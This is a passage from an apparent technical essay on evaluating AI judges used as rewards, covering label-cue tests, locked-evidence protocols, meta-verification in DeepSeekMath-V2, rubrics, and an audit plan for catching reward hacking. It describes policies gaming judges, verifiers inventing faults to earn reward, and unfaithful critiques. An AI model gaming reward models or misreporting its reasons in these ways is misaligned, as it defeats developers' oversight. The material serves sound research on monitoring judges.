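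Here φ stands for any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label. The researchers treat cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that ignores every label but gives extra marks for bullet points would satisfy both equations for labels, and its critiques could still attribute those marks to the astronomy.

They tested five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each on 1,000 comparisons of two summaries. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people who looked at 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

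- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: summary 1 carries the label of a language model and summary 2 that of a traditional summarizing program. (For the paraphrases, the second label is false despite the condition's name.)
- Flip: the same labels, swapped.
- Placebo: badges that look credible but carry no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the "true" ones and can revise its verdict.

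The baseline judge gave a verdict with a short explanation. A second version had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, works in three steps:

1. For each summary and each criterion, the judge writes a note that quotes the passages it relies on. It gives no verdict yet and cannot edit the notes later.
2. Using only these locked notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
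3. The judge adds up the scores to rank the summaries and writes a justification that refers only to the notes.

Each cell in the table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose summary 1, chose summary 2, and called a tie.

| Protocol | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 | 960 / 40 / 0 |
| Criteria first | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 540 / 220 / 240 |
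| Proof-Before-Preference | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

With locked notes, the labels had almost no effect. The other four judges behaved the same way, and no judge's count of ties changed by more than 14 in 1,000. In the Reveal-After condition, judges with locked notes changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% for the baseline. Considering criteria first gave little protection without the lock. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges that considered criteria first without locked notes shifted 9 to 14 points toward the padded summary, compared with 4 to 11 points for the baseline. With locked notes, the shift was at most 2 points.

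A judge that followed the labels should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, but baseline Gemma still chose summary 1 in 800 of 1,000 pairs. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time under both labelings. The net shift on the cue-swap measure was 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three. Adding labels clearly changed the baseline verdicts, but these results are weak evidence that the judges believed the labels. Some other feature of the labeled prompts seems to have favored summary 1. This also makes the revision rates puzzling. Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts after the reveal, although it had chosen the same summary under either labeling. Perhaps correcting the first prompt in a second one is enough to make a judge change its answer.

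Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much explanations changed when the verdict did not. They took the pairs on which a judge reached the same verdict with flipped labels as with none, and converted both explanations into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Then they calculated:

Drift = (1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations) / 2

A drift of 0 means identical explanations and 1 means opposite ones. The reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 look too high, because they would require a cosine similarity between −0.5 and −0.62, and two explanations of the same summaries should have a clearly positive one. The paper also defines the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the reported figures may be that share instead. The drift in the padding experiment is more believable, at 0.08 to 0.11 with locked notes, 0.14 to 0.18 for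 the baseline and 0.22 to 0.28 with criteria first. Even in that experiment, a change in wording is only a hint of unfaithfulness, because a judge can describe the same grounds in different words.

### Choosing which evidence to lock

Locked notes can still favor one answer. In the published prompt, the judge sees the labels while it writes the notes, so it could quote the best sentence of the summary it prefers and the clumsiest sentence of the other. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because every quotation would be genuine and the scores would follow from the notes. The lock prevents a judge from adding reasons after it has scored, but not from choosing quotations to fit a preference it formed before writing the notes. These judges showed little sign of such selection, though the summaries were nearly identical and gave them little to select from.

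Judges that collect evidence are also swayed by reports of earlier verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested them by adding a note to the prompt saying that someone had already reached a verdict. The note shifted verdicts substantially whatever source it cited, with a named human expert having the largest effect and an earlier AI judge the smallest. One judge's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 66.8%, though it was still the best in the pool.

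Developers can hide a date or an author label while the judge writes its notes, but not bullet points or a confident tone, because those are part of the answer. Developers can also take the evidence from somewhere other than the judge's notes. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge of websites receives a record of what happened when an AI system used each site, and marks each requirement as working, broken or unverifiable. This leaves the judge less freedom to pick convenient evidence, although the record depends on which buttons the system pressed.

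The ties are a more serious concern, because a judge that called every pair a tie would be unaffected by cues but useless. Calling ties was right for most of these pairs, but the paper doesn't establish that judges with locked notes can still recognize a clearly better summary. Its one test on clearly different summaries records no ties, and the paper doesn't state which protocol the judges used in that test.

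In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and tested how edits to the claims affected the verdicts. Some edits changed only a claim's style and should not have affected the verdict. Others changed its substance, for example by extending a finding about one basin to all basins, and human annotators confirmed that these called for a different verdict. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that its verdicts stayed the same for at least 90% of the style edits. On average, verdicts then stayed the same for 94.5% of the style edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits to substance. Stability under irrelevant changes is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good.

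Ties also hinder training, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers with equal scores. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false rulings with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a better policy after training in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though they weren't consistently more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also found that small models usually learned more from judges that gave the verdict first, which is another point against evidence-first protocols, at least with weak judges.

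### Checking whether the reported faults exist

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge of mathematical proofs and a second model to check its critiques. The judge, which they call a verifier, lists the faults in a proof and scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). Experts had scored the proofs used in training. At first, the verifier's reward depended on its output format and on how close its score came to the expert's:

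Score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaw. To prevent this, experts rated a set of the verifier's critiques, and the researchers used the ratings to train a meta-verifier, which is a meta-judge for proofs. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating of 0, 0.5 or 1 then became part of the reward:

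Reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's rating

The table applies this to a correctly formatted critique of a proof that deserves 0.5.

| Verifier's critique | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.5 and cites the real gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0.5 and cites the real gap and an invented error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives 0.5 and cites only an invented error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
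| Gives 1 and reports no faults | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which require it to accept any critique that reports no faults, even when the proof has obvious ones. The meta-verifier penalizes critiques for inventing faults, while the score reward is meant to penalize them for missing faults.

The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. As with the judges trained only on verdicts, measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it. Independent ratings by experts would be better evidence, and the paper reports none.

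The verifier then supplied the reward for a policy that wrote proofs. The policy also had to evaluate its own work, and this self-evaluation counted for 24% of its reward. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the policy correctly explained why it was worthless, and nothing if the policy called it perfect. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. The model used a great deal of computation, starting from 64 candidate proofs per problem and checking each one 64 times. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the meta-verifier, so it is unknown how much the meta-verifier contributed to these results.

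DeepSeekMath-V2 describes meta-verification as improving the verifier's faithfulness, but meta-verification only tests whether critiques are correct about the proof and consistent with the score. A verifier could pass by scoring proofs on their length and then searching for real faults that fit the score. R-Align has the same limitation, though its meta-judge compares critiques with reference reasons instead of looking for the faults directly.

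### Why proofs are easier than essays

When a judge reports an error in a proof, it can usually point to a particular line, and a competent reader can check whether that line follows from the ones before. A fatal gap also determines the score, regardless of the rest of the proof. For a short story, a judge might report that the dialogue feels flat. Another reader may disagree, and even if everyone agreed, there is no fixed rule for how many points to deduct or whether a good ending makes up for it.

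This difference shows in developers' instructions to their meta-judges. *ReflectRM* (2026), which covers ordinary conversations, prompts its meta-judge to choose which of two critiques is more insightful, accurate, fair and well reasoned. A fluent critique with an invented fault could win on every quality except accuracy. Some faults in writing, such as an ad that runs over its character limit or never names the product, are as easy to check as an error in a proof. Meta-verification could work well for these, with matters of taste left to people.

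### Checking the checker

A meta-judge is also a language model, so its verdicts may need checking too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on answers with and without a supporting explanation. Plausible explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by about 13 percentage points, and text written to persuade had no more effect than a plain justification. Of the wrong answers that judges had rated "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% when a plausible explanation was added and 10% when the added explanation offered no support.

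Reviewers can also repeat the mistake they are supposed to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 85% to 100% of the reviews that wrongly endorsed an answer, the AI critic had accepted the first model's interpretation of the problem and checked the answer against that instead of the problem statement. A meta-judge that reads a judge's critique before the answer could fail in the same way.

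If a third model, or meta-judge, checks the second, its verdict needs checking too. This is manageable if each check is easier than the one before it and the last rests on something already known. Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one, which is plausible for invented faults. But deciding whether a critique has missed something is as hard as reviewing the proof from scratch. Developers can test a meta-judge on reasoning with errors planted in known places. *C2-Faith* (2026) plants them by replacing one step in a sound chain of reasoning or deleting several. Different judges did best on different tasks, so a meta-judge that is good at spotting a bad step may still overlook a missing one.

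### Splitting a verdict into rulings

A rubric replaces one broad verdict with several narrow ones. Suppose a developer grades the earlier explanation of the seasons on three criteria: naming the tilt of the axis as the cause (5 points), getting the figures right (3 points), and being easy to follow (2 points). The judge answers yes, no and yes, and a program adds up the points to give 7.

An auditor can now check each ruling against the reply. Because a program computes the score from the rulings, the critique cannot misstate how that was done. A swap test also becomes more informative. If the score drops to 5 when the bullet points become a paragraph, the developer can see that "easy to follow" was the ruling that changed. If layout affects only that ruling, it can move the score by at most 2 points. But bullet points might also make the judge more lenient about the facts, and the critique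 for each ruling can still be unfaithful. Rubrics did not stop policies from exploiting the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

A rubric also needs good criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by people with criteria written by models, using 1,147 pairs of answers. Human annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions for each request without seeing the answers. The table shows how often some of the judges chose the answer that people preferred.

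| Judge | No criteria | Judge's own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges in this comparison scored 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with their own. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs of answers, because the researchers deliberately kept difficult ones. In many of these, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges did worse than chance without criteria.

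GPT-4o-mini's accuracy did not improve with more computation, going from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. The model-written rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and 54% to 76% of their own criteria matched nothing on the human list. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, though some may be sensible points that the annotators left out.

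In one failure, a user wrote, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to notice this and ask. The model-written rubric required a calculation, so it favored an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. An auditor who checked the rulings would have found them accurate, because the mistake was in the criteria. The criteria were written down, though, so the auditor could have checked them too.

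Judges sometimes ignored good criteria as well. In one case, the human rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better explanation. If a program had computed the verdict from the judge's rulings on each criterion, the judge could not have ignored the requirement. Simply adding up the rulings can still produce the wrong verdict, because an answer can make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting several trivial ones. Developers therefore need to decide in advance which criteria are mandatory, and what happens when both answers meet them all.

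### Changing the stated reason

None of these methods directly shows that a verdict depended on the reasons given for it. Showing that requires changing a reason and checking whether the verdict changes too, which can be done in two ways.

The experimenter can edit the answer, as in the example of the seasons. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this to test explanations of a reward model's scores. It adds the feature named in the explanation to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and checks whether both scores move as predicted. If both do, that is good evidence that the feature matters, but other features may matter too.

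Alternatively, the experimenter can edit the critique. Suppose a judge writes, "The reply correctly names the tilt of the axis". Before the judge gives its score, the experimenter changes the sentence to say that the reply wrongly blames the distance from the Sun, then lets the judge continue. If the score is still 8, that sentence probably had little influence. If the score falls, the critique affects the verdict, although the bullet points may have affected it too. This test works only when the judge writes its critique before its score.

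An unchanged score is hard to interpret if the judge detected that the edited sentence was false and ignored it. *RFEval* (2026), which edits the reasoning of 12 open-weight models on general tasks, counts such silent corrections as unfaithful even when the final answer is right. The model may have reasoned well, but its text doesn't show how it got from the stated reasoning to the answer.

No published study appears to have edited a judge's own critique and measured whether the verdict changed to match. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, which edited the criterion instead. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether answers to medical questions met a criterion. The researchers reversed the criterion's meaning and left the answer unchanged, so the verdict should have reversed too. It did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2%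 for answers written by Llama. In another test, they kept the criterion and compared an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

If a judge gives the same ruling whether a criterion requires something or forbids it, a critique that cites the criterion can't be a faithful account of that ruling. But the judge was small and old, and another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers. Bagaria and colleagues checked these by hand, though they acknowledge that errors in the answers may explain some of the failures. The percentages are too low for a good judge, but they are weak evidence of how current large models would behave.

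Access to a model's internals gives only limited help in checking the reasons for a verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) altered the activations of open-weight judges, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and found that some of these changes altered the verdict. The paper distinguishes information that a researcher can read from a judge's activations, information that can influence the verdict, and information that the judge used in a particular case, and it establishes only the first two.

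Intervention tests are safer as audits that the judge never trains on than as a source of reward. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses a related reward for a judge that enforces safety policies, based partly on whether its verdict is right with reasoning and whether it is right without. This encourages useful reasoning, but that reasoning may not be a complete account of the verdict. *CRoS* (2026) describes a worse outcome in models that solve number puzzles. When training rewarded a model for changing its answer after someone inserted errors into its reasoning, 12% of its reasoning contained self-correction, compared with 18% after outcome-only training, and 31% contained exploration of alternatives, compared with 80%. The models appeared more dependent on their reasoning partly because they had become worse at noticing mistakes in it.

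### An audit plan for a judge used as a reward

Suppose a developer wants to train a policy to explain science to the public. An AI judge will score each answer from 0 to 10 and write a critique. The numbers below are invented.

Before training, the developer collects 800 answers from the policy, makes one edit at a time and has the judge score the original and edited versions. Some edits should not affect the score, and at least one should.

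| Edit | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| None (the judge scores the same answer again) | 0.0 |
| Paragraphs become bullet points | +0.4 |
| An apology at the start | 0.0 |
| A claim to have checked every fact | +0.1 |
| A central fact becomes false | −0.3 |

The first row measures noise, which varies a lot by question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate on repeated comparisons ranged from 0% to 46%. The last row shows whether the judge responds to quality at all. Here, bullet points help an answer more than a false central fact hurts it, so the developer should repair or replace the judge before going further.

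The sample has to be fairly large because even a bonus of 0.1 can steer GRPO when answers are otherwise equal. If the score changes have a standard deviation of about one point, 800 answers give roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1. The developer should also count how many critiques mention the bullet points when they raised the score, to learn whether reading critiques later could reveal this bias. These swap tests can catch a habit before the policy learns it, but only if someone thought to test for it. They would not have caught "Thought Process:" unless the developer had also submitted some empty answers.

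During training, a second judge scores a few hundred of the newest answers every 100 steps. Its scores never enter the reward. If the training judge's average rises while the second judge's falls, the policy has probably found a weakness in the training judge that the second judge doesn't share. This check would have exposed the reward hacking that occurred with Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges. It could easily have missed the policies that invented rules, since those also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. A second judge from a different company is a better choice, though it may still share some of the training judge's weaknesses.

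People therefore need to read some answers too, perhaps 50 at each check. They should grade each answer before they see the judge's score or critique, because Jain and colleagues found that reasons for a wrong verdict can mislead people. A random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one example of a habit that affects 10% of answers, but only a 39% chance for a habit that affects 1%. Readers would have noticed the stock phrases and pointless refusals immediately. A wrong sum in a fluent solution is much easier to miss, so a program should check whatever it can.

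These grades can also be used to evaluate the judge. In *SA-Bench* (2026), the judge had to find evidence in a code repository before scoring. The researchers checked 200 of its scores by hand and agreed with about 87% of them. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a bad judge but not a slight decline in accuracy. The disagreements clustered around the boundary between two neighboring scores, so the check also showed which part of the scale was least reliable.

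Finally, the developer repeats the swap tests on the policy's newest answers, because the earlier tests covered only answers written before training. A program lists the words, phrases and layouts that have become more common since training began, which can catch cues that nobody listed in advance. Suppose that 60% of answers now claim to have checked every fact, up from 1%, and that deleting the claim lowers the score by 0.5. The policy has then learned to add a sentence that doesn't help the reader, and it may have found a wording that raises the score more than the one in the original test. Someone still has to decide whether each feature is irrelevant, because a policy might also learn to give more worked examples, which do help.

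Some exploits don't depend on a phrase that can be deleted. For example, a policy may have become better at making wrong explanations sound right. The developer can check for this by inserting false central facts into the newest answers, as in the original test. If an error that used to lower the score by 0.3 points now lowers it by only 0.05, the judge has largely stopped penalizing errors in the policy's current style, and further training on its scores is unlikely to make the answers more accurate.

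When one of these tests fails, the developer has to repair the judge, return to a version of the policy from before the habit spread, and keep the affected answers out of later training data, since reused answers may have helped the goblins spread.
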